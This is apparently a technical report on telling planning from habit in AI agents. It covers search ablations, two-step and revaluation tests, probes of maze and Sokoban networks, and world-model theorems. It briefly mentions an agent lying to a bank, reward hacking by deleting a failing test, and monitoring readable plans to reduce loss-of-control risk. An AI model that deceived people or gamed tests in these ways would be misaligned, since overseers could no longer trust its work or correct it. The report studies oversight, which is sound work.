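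Wei and colleagues point out that a reward used in search guides one attempt and leaves the weights unchanged, while a reward used in training changes how the model behaves from then on. Developers can also train the model on the best paths that a search found. The model may then produce the chosen action without searching, so switching the search off doesn't remove all of the reward's influence. An assessor should ask whether the developer has trained the model this way.

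### How much of the result comes from search

A planning scaffold calls the model many times for each decision. Any improvement might come from the extra tries, better instructions or a filter that removes illegal moves, rather than from comparing possible futures. An ablation separates these explanations by removing one part at a time.

| Task and model | Model alone | Without search | With search |
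|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, LLaMA-33B | 3% | 5% (any of ten tries succeeds) | 54% |
| School mathematics, LLaMA-33B | 29% | 47% (vote among ten answers) | 52% (vote among the search's answers) |
| Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 | 46% | 32% (scaffold with its search removed) | 74% |

The Blocksworld row averages Hao and colleagues' results over 201 puzzles, with ten rounds of search. Ten ordinary tries hardly helped, so resampling can't explain RAP's success. But RAP also restricted the model to legal moves and used code to measure progress, and the ordinary tries had neither advantage. In mathematics, voting among ten ordinary answers was enough to gain 17 of the 22 points.

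The Tower of Hanoi results come from *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023). In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper rewords the puzzle as moving numbers between lists, so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions from its training data. Its scaffold, the Modular Agentic Planner, uses separate copies of GPT-4 to set a subgoal, propose moves, reject illegal ones, predict results, estimate how many steps remain and check whether the goal has been reached.

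GPT-4 alone solved 11% of the puzzles without worked examples and 46% with two. The full planner solved 74%, but only 32% without its tree search and 27% without the module that rejects illegal moves, so checking the rules mattered about as much as looking ahead. Looking two moves ahead solved 72% of the puzzles, compared with 55% for one move. Looking three moves ahead used 50% more model calls than two and brought no improvement.

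Without its search, the planner did worse than GPT-4 given two examples. The 42-point loss from removing search therefore overstates what the whole scaffold adds to GPT-4, which is 28 points. The test was also small, with 24 puzzles.

Mondal and colleagues also ran a kind of revaluation test. They described a set of connected rooms, two of which held rewards, and then changed the rewards. The planner found the right path 48% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 with examples. Software designed to plan can still fail to adjust to changed rewards, so finding a search loop in the code doesn't replace testing the agent.

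Gu and colleagues ran the ablation that best isolates prediction. They kept WebDreamer's scoring model but removed the predictions, so it scored the actions alone. This did slightly better than acting without comparing actions, and much worse than the full scaffold. The predictions evidently contributed most of the gain, though the gain was modest. With GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live sites. On another set of live tasks, it solved 26 out of 104 instead of 21.

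An assessor can repeat this comparison on the agent in question, using the same model and the same tasks throughout:

| Version of the agent | Invented success rate |
|---|---|
| Acts on its first proposal | 40% |
| Spends the same number of model calls on extra attempts and a vote | 44% |
| Scores the proposals without predictions | 46% |
| Full scaffold | 60% |
| Full scaffold, with the predicted outcomes swapped between actions | 35% |

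With these figures, the predictions account for 14 of the 20 points gained, and swapping them lowers performance, so the agent's choices depend on them. If the swap made no difference, the scores would depend on something else, such as how sensible each action sounds.

The assessor should also count how often the scaffold overrides the first proposal. If it does so in 5 of 100 decisions, most of the agent's behaviour comes directly from the language model. Each override is still worth reading, because any one of them could be the decision to lie to the bank.

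### Whether search still helps newer models

These gains are out of date, because LLaMA-33B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not trained in long reasoning as current reasoning models are. A reasoning model can compare options in its own writing before the scaffold does anything. Wei and colleagues report that tree search routinely brings gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer reliably. However, their baseline always takes the most probable next token, which is a weak comparison for a model that already backtracks in its reasoning.

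The closest test on newer models is *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026). It let nine models, including GPT-5, try out actions in a copy of the environment before acting for real, in tasks such as crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes to marked squares. Most models did worse on average when they had access to the copy. The GPT-5 family was the exception. The copy was exact, so bad predictions can't explain the drop.

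Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and some misused its results about 15% of the time. Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how the models chose what to simulate, interpreted the results and acted on them. Making simulation compulsory didn't reliably help. So an agent with a simulator shouldn't count as a planner until its records show that it uses the simulator and that the results change its choices.

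The experiment mostly concerns models that decide when to simulate, whereas WebDreamer's code makes the comparison every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a search loop would add to a strong reasoning model in late 2026. The only way to find out for a particular agent is to run the ablation.

Search can also happen inside the model instead of the scaffold. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained a language model on complete search trees, including the failed branches, so that it explores several paths within a single generated text. The code around such a model may contain no search, so an assessor who read only that code would miss the search the model does.

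### Goals and plans in readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that scaffolds make a catastrophe from losing control of AI much less likely. The agents they describe store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold feeds to a language model to decide what to do next. For example, one such agent in a simulated town called Smallville spent the day asking people to vote for him in a local election, and anyone could have read his goal of running and his plan.

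They expect three benefits. First, developers can state a goal in words instead of encoding it as a reward. In one experiment, a robot that earned reward for raising the underside of a red brick learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it, whereas a language model would distinguish the two. Second, developers can use words to separate means from ends. Agents that learned by reward to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when they had few chests to open, but a developer can tell a language agent what the keys are for. Third, people can read the plans and stop a dangerous one.

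To quantify this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's probabilities for four conditions: that safe systems are hard to build (0.4), that unsafe ones seek power (0.65), that they succeed on a large scale (0.4), and that the result is a catastrophe (0.95). These multiply to about 10%. They divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which gives 0.05%. With milder reductions, they get 1.9%.

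Those reductions aren't independent, because they all require the stored text to govern the agent. If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and the risk then stays at 10%, the overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.05%, or about 3%, which is about sixty times the 0.05% estimate.

Critics replied that reinforcement learning on the underlying model can undo the benefits, because it creates tendencies stored in the weights and not in the file of goals. The file may still contain "fix the program" after the model has learned that deleting a failing test earns the reward. Training may also favour plans that nobody would have anticipated, or reasoning that people can't follow.

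Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that if the language model developed goals of its own, it would struggle to pursue them, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent and its weights don't change while the agent runs. But WebDreamer's prompt opens by describing the model as an autonomous agent navigating a browser. The weights may stay fixed during a task, but developers now use rewards from agent tasks to train the next version. Van Duijn and colleagues say the harness itself may do reinforcement learning from the agent's own actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but many current language agents are also trained that way.

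Readable plans can still help catch some bad actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a second model grade each plan for danger, which would probably catch the lie to the bank. This works only when the agent follows its written plan, which agents don't always do. The amount of text is also a problem. The Modular Agentic Planner made about 43 model calls, with some 50,000 tokens of input, for a puzzle that takes four or five moves.

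The argument is strongest for an agent whose model has had little outcome-based training and whose code demonstrably carries out the stored plan. If the model has been trained heavily on agent tasks, neither 0.05% nor 1.9% is a reasonable estimate without evidence that the stored text still controls what the agent does. An assessor can begin to collect that evidence by editing the stored goal, changing nothing else, and checking whether the agent's actions change to match.

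## Testing behaviour for planning and habit

An assessor can read a scaffold's code to see whether the scaffold compares possible futures, but not whether the language model inside it does. To test for that, the assessor can put the agent in situations where a planner and a habit learner would choose differently. Psychologists have designed such situations for people and animals, and researchers have rewritten several of them as text for language models.

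### The two-step task

A revaluation test normally interrupts the subject's practice to spoil a reward. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and four colleagues published a task that instead builds small surprises into the practice itself. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) uses a space-travel version of this task.

On each trip, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship lands on its intended planet 70% of the time (a common transition) and on the other planet 30% of the time (a rare one). There the player trades with one of two aliens and receives treasure or junk. The chances of treasure change over time, so the player has to keep learning.

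Suppose the player boards the ship to X, lands on Y instead and receives treasure. A habit learner becomes more likely to board the ship to X again, because that choice came before a reward. A planner becomes more likely to switch ships, because the treasure was on Y and the other ship usually goes there. With invented numbers, the two players might repeat their last choice of ship at these rates:

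| Last trip | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rare transition, treasure | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Common transition, junk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare transition, junk | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The score for planning is

(rewarded common − rewarded rare) − (unrewarded common − unrewarded rare).

The habit learner scores (0.8 − 0.8) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and the planner scores (0.8 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.6. A player who acts like each half the time scores 0.3.

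A score of 0 isn't enough to diagnose habit, because a player who chooses by coin toss also scores 0, and so does one who boards the same ship 90% of the time whatever happens. Of these three, only the habit learner repeats its choice more often after treasure (0.8) than after junk (0.5). An assessor should therefore report that difference alongside the score.

People seem to mix planning and habit. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used data from 548 people who each played 200 rounds of a task. A formula that combines habit with planning fitted their choices slightly better than one with habit alone (255 against 258, where lower is better). Programs that a language model wrote and revised to fit the data scored about 221. People evidently do things in this task that neither standard formula captures,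 and a language model may too.

### Early language models as players

Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the task to 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude-1 and many versions of LLaMA-2. Each model read a list of its earlier trips and chose the next ship. The commercial models that could do the task at all scored at least as high for planning as the average person, and GPT-4 scored well above that. Larger models tended to score higher, though the sizes of the commercial models were partly guesswork.

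The prompt also affected the planning score. For five of the models, an instruction to break the problem into smaller steps raised the score by 65% on average, and an instruction to first step back and state the relevant principles raised it by 119%. The weights were the same, so a planning score measures the model and prompt together.

One game of 20 trips contains only about six rare transitions, so its score has a standard error of roughly 0.5, nearly as large as the planner's score of 0.6. Averaging over the 100 games that Coda-Forno and colleagues ran by default reduces the error to about 0.05.

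The wording poses a more serious problem. People see two abstract pictures and have to learn where each one leads, but the language models read about a "spaceship to planet Y", which reveals the usual destination. A model could get the planner's score without predicting anything, by following a simple rule: board the ship named after the planet where treasure last turned up, and avoid the one named after a planet that gave junk.

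These results are now out of date, and two-step scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The effect of the two prompts suggests that models trained to write long reasoning could score quite differently.

### Changing rewards and routes

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the original animal experiments. It tested eight language models of the time for cognitive maps, which are internal records of how places or things connect. An animal can use such a map to find a route it has never taken.

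In a typical prompt, the reader starts in a lobby. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The right first choice is room 2. The prompt then changes one part of this world without mentioning the lobby:

- **Changed reward.** The reader is suddenly in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there. The chest in room 6 is the same as before.
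- **Changed route.** The door from room 3 now leads to room 6, and the door from room 4 leads to room 5.

In both cases room 1 becomes the right first choice, and working this out requires combining the new fact with the old ones. Other prompts added shortcuts and blocked doors, replaced rooms with people or objects, or used larger networks of up to 16 places.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
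| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Find the best reward, nothing changed | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Changed reward | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Changed reward that calls for a new policy | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Changed route | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The scores are averages out of 1, and they cover the larger networks as well as the six rooms. GPT-4 found the best reward at least as often after most of the changes as when nothing had changed. The averages may cover different mixes of networks, so the comparison is rough, but it means that habit can't explain most of GPT-4's failures after a change, because GPT-4 often failed to find the route even when nothing had changed. Habit is a more plausible explanation for the score of 0.21, though a harder problem would produce the same drop.

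The typical errors support the same conclusion. In networks with several dense clusters, the models invented connections, took long routes to neighbouring places and went round in circles. With the randomness of its output set to zero, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. Yet the models could list the individual connections correctly when asked. Explaining breadth-first search, a standard search method, helped only in some cases.

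Momennejad and colleagues conclude that these models couldn't plan without help. They suspect the successes came from copying a route already written in the prompt and changing one step. The prompt for the six-room example contains both complete routes, but the prompts for the clustered networks give only single connections, and performance collapsed on those.

They also cite earlier work in which even strong model-based programs, including AlphaZero's successor MuZero, failed to adjust when the reward changed.

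### Altered mazes and useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a more recent reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Because its weights are public, they could examine its internal activity as well as its choices. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two points.

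The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest mazes to 79% on the largest. It was 100% on open floors and 67% in the densest mazes. On an open floor, the rule "move towards the goal" is always right, so the perfect score is not evidence of planning. In dense mazes the rule often leads into a dead end and planning is harder, so agents that follow the rule and agents that plan should both do worse.

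To test whether the model just favoured certain layouts, the researchers altered 300 mazes in four ways. They mirrored them, rotated them, transposed them (exchanged rows and columns), and swapped the start with the goal. None of the alterations made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence against fixed routines such as "go right, then down", which would fail in a rotated maze. But the rule "move towards the goal" would still work after all of these changes, so the result doesn't distinguish it from planning.

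Another set of mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the door was gone but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a maze with two equally short paths, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. It succeeded in 71% of attempts with the key present and 76% without it, but with about 100 attempts of each kind, that gap could easily be chance.

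Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, which would make the key a cue for a habit. But the instructions also explained what keys and doors do, so a planner that had misread the map might fetch the key in case it was needed.

The model did much worse when fog hid the squares it had not yet seen. It retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards known dead ends, and it reasoned almost entirely about the next move. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes. The researchers describe this part as initial testing and give no error rates, but the results are a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will plan well when it has to remember where it has been.

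### Reading maps and moves from the model's activity

The same study used probes, small programs trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the maze from activity recorded just before the model began to reason, and it labelled about 70–76% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but missed many walls.

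The reconstructed maze is an imprecise picture of the present situation, not a world model, but it may explain some mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The model may have chosen sensibly from a poor map, though random errors in the map would also make some wrong moves look right by chance.

A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity recorded after the reasoning and 42% using activity recorded before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

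Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting five moves, because people and programs crossing a maze often keep going in the same direction. If the model did so 65% of the time, a probe that predicted only the first move, with 42% accuracy, and repeated it would get all five right in about 0.42 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.5% of cases. The reported five-move accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model's activity encoded a five-move plan.

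Information can also be present in a network without affecting what it does. The researchers tested this by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. Replacing it in single layers, at the points where the probes worked, did not change the moves. The probes show that a rough map is available to the model, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

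### Whether agents carry out their declared plans

Most agents write down a plan, which would be useful evidence of planning if they followed it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three recent models did so on household tasks (ALFWorld), websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model first declared a plan, then worked in an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and observing, with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

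| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The agents followed short plans far more often than long ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 50% of its plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven. Longer plans offer more chances to miss a step, but if Gemma had been as likely to follow each step in a long plan as in a short one, it would have followed about 36% of the longer plans.

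However, an agent that leaves its plan isn't necessarily acting from habit. A good planner that intends to search three drawers would skip the other two if it found the mug in the first. And keeping to a plan doesn't show that the agent predicted anything when it wrote the plan. The check is also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

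Including a plan in the prompt made little difference. DeepSeek completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks without one and 48% with one. When software forced it to work through several candidate plans and kept the best attempt, DeepSeek completed 92%. That method carries out each plan in the environment and compares the real results, so much of the gain may come from having several tries. With three tries using a different method, which divides the task into subgoals, the agent completed 96%.

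The low figures are a reason for assessors not to classify an agent by its plan. Another model's ratings of plan quality were also almost unrelated to success on the same tasks, with correlations no higher than 0.18. A sensible ten-step plan is evidence that the model can write such a plan, and Oota and colleagues give good reason to check the agent's actions separately.

### Other explanations for a pass or a failure

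If a prompt lays out every route, an agent can pass the test by copying. The prompt should instead list single connections in a jumbled order, so that no complete route appears. It should also omit labels such as "the ship to planet X".

The agent may also have seen the test in training. Descriptions of the two-step task have been public since 2011, and Coda-Forno and colleagues took their text version from an earlier published study. Momennejad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain a figure from one of the original papers and took its failure as a sign that it hadn't learned the answers. This is weak evidence, because a model can learn a strategy without remembering a figure. Since changing the names isn't enough either, it is better to change the task's structure so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, for example by making each ship land on the *other* planet 70% of the time.

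An agent can fail because its abilities are weak, as GPT-4 probably did in the clustered networks. The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the agent could have made the right choice.

The hardest problem is that reading about past behaviour doesn't change a language model's weights. Pressing a lever 500 times changes the connections in a rat's brain, but a model that reads a record of 500 earlier trips only has more text in its context. Its choice shows how it uses a written history, not how firmly reward training has fixed a tendency in its weights, which is what most worries about habit concern. To test for such a tendency, the assessor has to start from something the agent practised during training.

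### A protocol with a control condition

Suppose the developer's records show that reward training strengthened a coding agent's tendency to run the full set of tests after every edit. The assessor wants to know whether the agent will stop doing this when it becomes a bad idea.

1. Fix the configuration, meaning the model, instructions, reasoning setting and scaffold, and record it with the results.
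2. Confirm the tendency by counting how often the agent runs the full set when nobody has mentioned costs.
3. Write a relevant change. For example, a note in the project files might explain that each full run now takes the customer's shop offline for ten minutes, and that a quick check covers the same code. The note shouldn't tell the agent what to do.
4. Write a control change of similar length and tone that shouldn't alter the choice. The note might explain that each restart of an old mail server, which the task never uses, now takes the shop offline for ten minutes.
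5. Test the agent's ability separately. Describe the costs in a neutral puzzle, with different names and without the familiar routine, and ask which check to run.
6. Count only the first choice after the agent has read the note. Later choices may reflect what it has just experienced.
7. Repeat with many projects and wordings, in a disposable copy of the system, and start each attempt afresh.

The main result is the share of attempts in which the agent changes its choice after the relevant note, minus the share in which it does so after the control note. With 100 attempts of each kind, the standard error of this difference is at most about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points or more is unlikely to be chance. Four invented agents illustrate how to read the numbers:

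| Agent | Solves the neutral puzzle | Changes after the relevant note | Changes after the control note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 5% | It adjusts to the new outcome |
| B | 95% | 15% | 5% | It can work out the answer but keeps to its routine |
| C | 50% | 45% | 40% | It doesn't understand the situation |
| D | 95% | 85% | 80% | It becomes cautious after any warning |

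The assessor needs the control note to tell agent D from agent A, and the puzzle makes it harder to mistake a less erratic version of agent C for agent B. The assessor should also check that agent B opened and read the note.

If the developer can supply copies of the model from several points in reward training, the assessor can repeat the test on each, much as Adams compared rats after 100 and 500 presses. Habit becomes the better explanation if the later copies solve the puzzle as well as the earlier ones but respond less to the relevant note.

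Agent A has passed the revaluation test, but it may have done so by predicting the shop's closure or by following a learned rule such as "avoid anything described as harmful in the notes". The assessor can make such a rule less useful by splitting the information between two files. The first would contain the fact that full runs restart a certain database, and the second the fact that restarting this database closes the shop, so neither file alone would connect the tests with the harm. An agent that still switches has combined the two facts, either in its written reasoning or inside the network. Repeating the attempts with written reasoning switched off would help to show which.

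## Looking inside the network for plans and world models

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the coding agent gave up its full test runs because it predicted harm or because it followed a learned rule. Researchers who have a network's weights can examine its computation. The clearest results come from a small network that plays a puzzle game. They show that a model-free training algorithm can produce a network that plans.

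### A puzzle player trained without a world model

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes around a small warehouse onto four marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this game by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent earned rewards for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing, and nothing in the program predicted the results of the agent's moves. The best design, DRC, runs three layers of memory cells three times before each move, carrying its internal activity from one run to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate possible futures. When the researchers raised the number of boxes to seven, DRC's success fell by only 3.5%.

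They also made the trained agent begin with up to ten moves that had no effect. These moves only gave the network more time to compute, yet its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler network without a grid-shaped memory didn't improve.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. A network counted as planning if it coped with new layouts, learned from little data and performed better with extra computing time. A large collection of good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so their results did not show what the network was doing internally.

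### Reading and editing its plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent to see whether it plans. They counted it as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions.

The researchers began by training probes on the network's memory, which has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. One probe used a square's numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and did far better than a similar probe that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected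 paths from boxes to targets.

The paths also changed before the agent moved. Several grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. On some boards, the arrows first traced a blocked route and then switched to a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

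For the edits, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. For each possible prediction, the probe has a pattern of 32 weights, and adding that pattern to a square's 32 numbers pushes the network towards that prediction. They added the "never" pattern along the short route and a single arrow pattern at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

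| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe's patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode. The edit specified only the first part of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly a selection of boards on which the arrows changed.

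Later work on the same design suggests that an agent may be planning even if extra thinking time doesn't improve its performance. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of those without it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies individual channels in the network that represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or much later.

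Sokoban suits this research unusually well because the network's memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that model-free training can't produce a planner.

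### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model has no internal board, and its actions are words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. It found that before starting a line of verse, the model identifies words that could rhyme at the end, and these words then shape the whole line. For example, if the previous line ended in "night", "light" and "bright" might both be active before the model writes the next line.

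*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires a model's representation of a future word to influence the words that lead up to it before the model counts as planning. For example, a model has to write "an" before "owl", so the test is whether its representation of "owl" causes it to write "an". Finding the future word inside the network isn't enough. The paper gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, even though the task needs no planning.

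The same test applies to an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where the model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. An "Austin" representation that is active before the model writes "is" counts as backward planning only if it helps cause the model to write "is". Otherwise, the model has just computed the answer early.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise requires more evidence than a successful probe. It tests whether the network's internal activity influences the output by copying that activity between runs, as in the maze study of GPT-OSS-20B. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests than Anthropic's and applies them to rhymes and question answering.

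Claude's rhymes meet the stricter standard if the active words shape the line. But the model may pick "light" over "bright" because the association is stronger, without predicting how either line would turn out. Planning a line of verse is also different from predicting what a command will do to a server.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. They can plan in their written reasoning, so a hidden plan is harder to separate from a written one. In the maze study, probes found a rough map but didn't establish that the model used it to choose its moves. Rewriting a reasoning model's internal plan, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's, would provide much stronger evidence, but such experiments are hard to find.

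### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

We can also infer that an agent has a world model from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof applies however the agent was trained, and it shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices alone, which helps when the weights are private.

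In this method, the assessor gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a faulty machine works 70% of the time when someone presses its button, but the assessor doesn't know this figure. The agent can either turn left first, then press the button ten times and have the machine work at most r times, or turn right first, then press it ten times and have the machine work more than r times. An agent that knows how often the machine works will pick the goal that is more likely to succeed, and its first turn shows the assessor which one it picked.

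| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The agent switches from right to left at r = 7. From the switch alone, the assessor can work out that the machine's success rate lies between about 65% and 74%. More presses would narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every action in every situation would give a complete transition model.

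Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain situation, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. With n = 1,001, it is at most 0.024. At that length, even an agent with δ = 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model, because the bound is 0.071. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard and know almost nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

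The theorem doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal immediately, but not how likely. If one button works 60% of the time and another 50%, it presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out useful bounds on these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. Such an agent may still have a world model, but its success isn't evidence of one.

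The other assumptions exclude much of what language-model agents do. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of situations, and the agent must see its situation completely and always make the same choice in the same situation. Every situation must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a database or pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

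Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model's average error was still low.

### Objections and extensions

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's goals feel unnatural. Succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual probabilities, so the conclusion is close to the assumption. They instead consider an agent that maximizes a single reward. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about an environment with n situations and m actions gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it by learning the agent's best policy.

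With 20 situations and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy supplies about one bit for every 41 probabilities. An agent trained for one job can therefore do it perfectly while its policy reveals very little about how its environment works. How much the theorem implies about a real agent depends on the range of goals the agent can achieve, which an assessor would have to test.

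Two other papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their situation, provided δ is below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partial observation, for environments the tester can restart.

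Cifuentes's proof also shows that the test goals can require very little planning. When the agent sees only part of its situation, a policy that moves at random after its first action does as well as any other, because the goals have no time limit. The agent only has to reason at the start, when it works out which goal is more likely to be achieved. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

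Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a giant table listing the right move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An assessor could extract a world model from the table with either-or questions, even though looking up a move involves no comparison of options. The theorem therefore supports calling a sufficiently general agent model-based under the world-model definition, but not under the decision-time definition.

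### A street map that couldn't exist

A network can also give plausible directions without a coherent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) takes Manhattan routes generated by a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and reconstructs the street map they imply. The method uses real streets wherever these can explain a route, but the resulting maps still contain streets that run in physically impossible directions. The researchers added artificial errors to routes from the real map to test whether a correct map plus a few slips could explain this, and concluded that it couldn't.

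This result is compatible with the theorem. A network with an incoherent map may do well on ordinary routes, but it should fail at some goals, such as finding an unusual way around several closed roads. An assessor who tested only ordinary routes would miss the problem.

The experiment used networks trained on routes, so it doesn't show how coherent current language models' world models are. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives some reason to expect larger models to plan ahead more, but a model can plan ahead using an inaccurate map. Researchers would have to reconstruct a newer model's map in the same way to find out whether it differs.

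### Present, used to choose, or used to compare

It takes separate evidence to show that a network contains a world model, that it uses the model to choose actions, and that it uses the model to compare alternatives. People often treat these three findings as one.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A world model is present | A small probe or a set of either-or questions recovers what would follow from different actions | A probe that recovers only the present situation |
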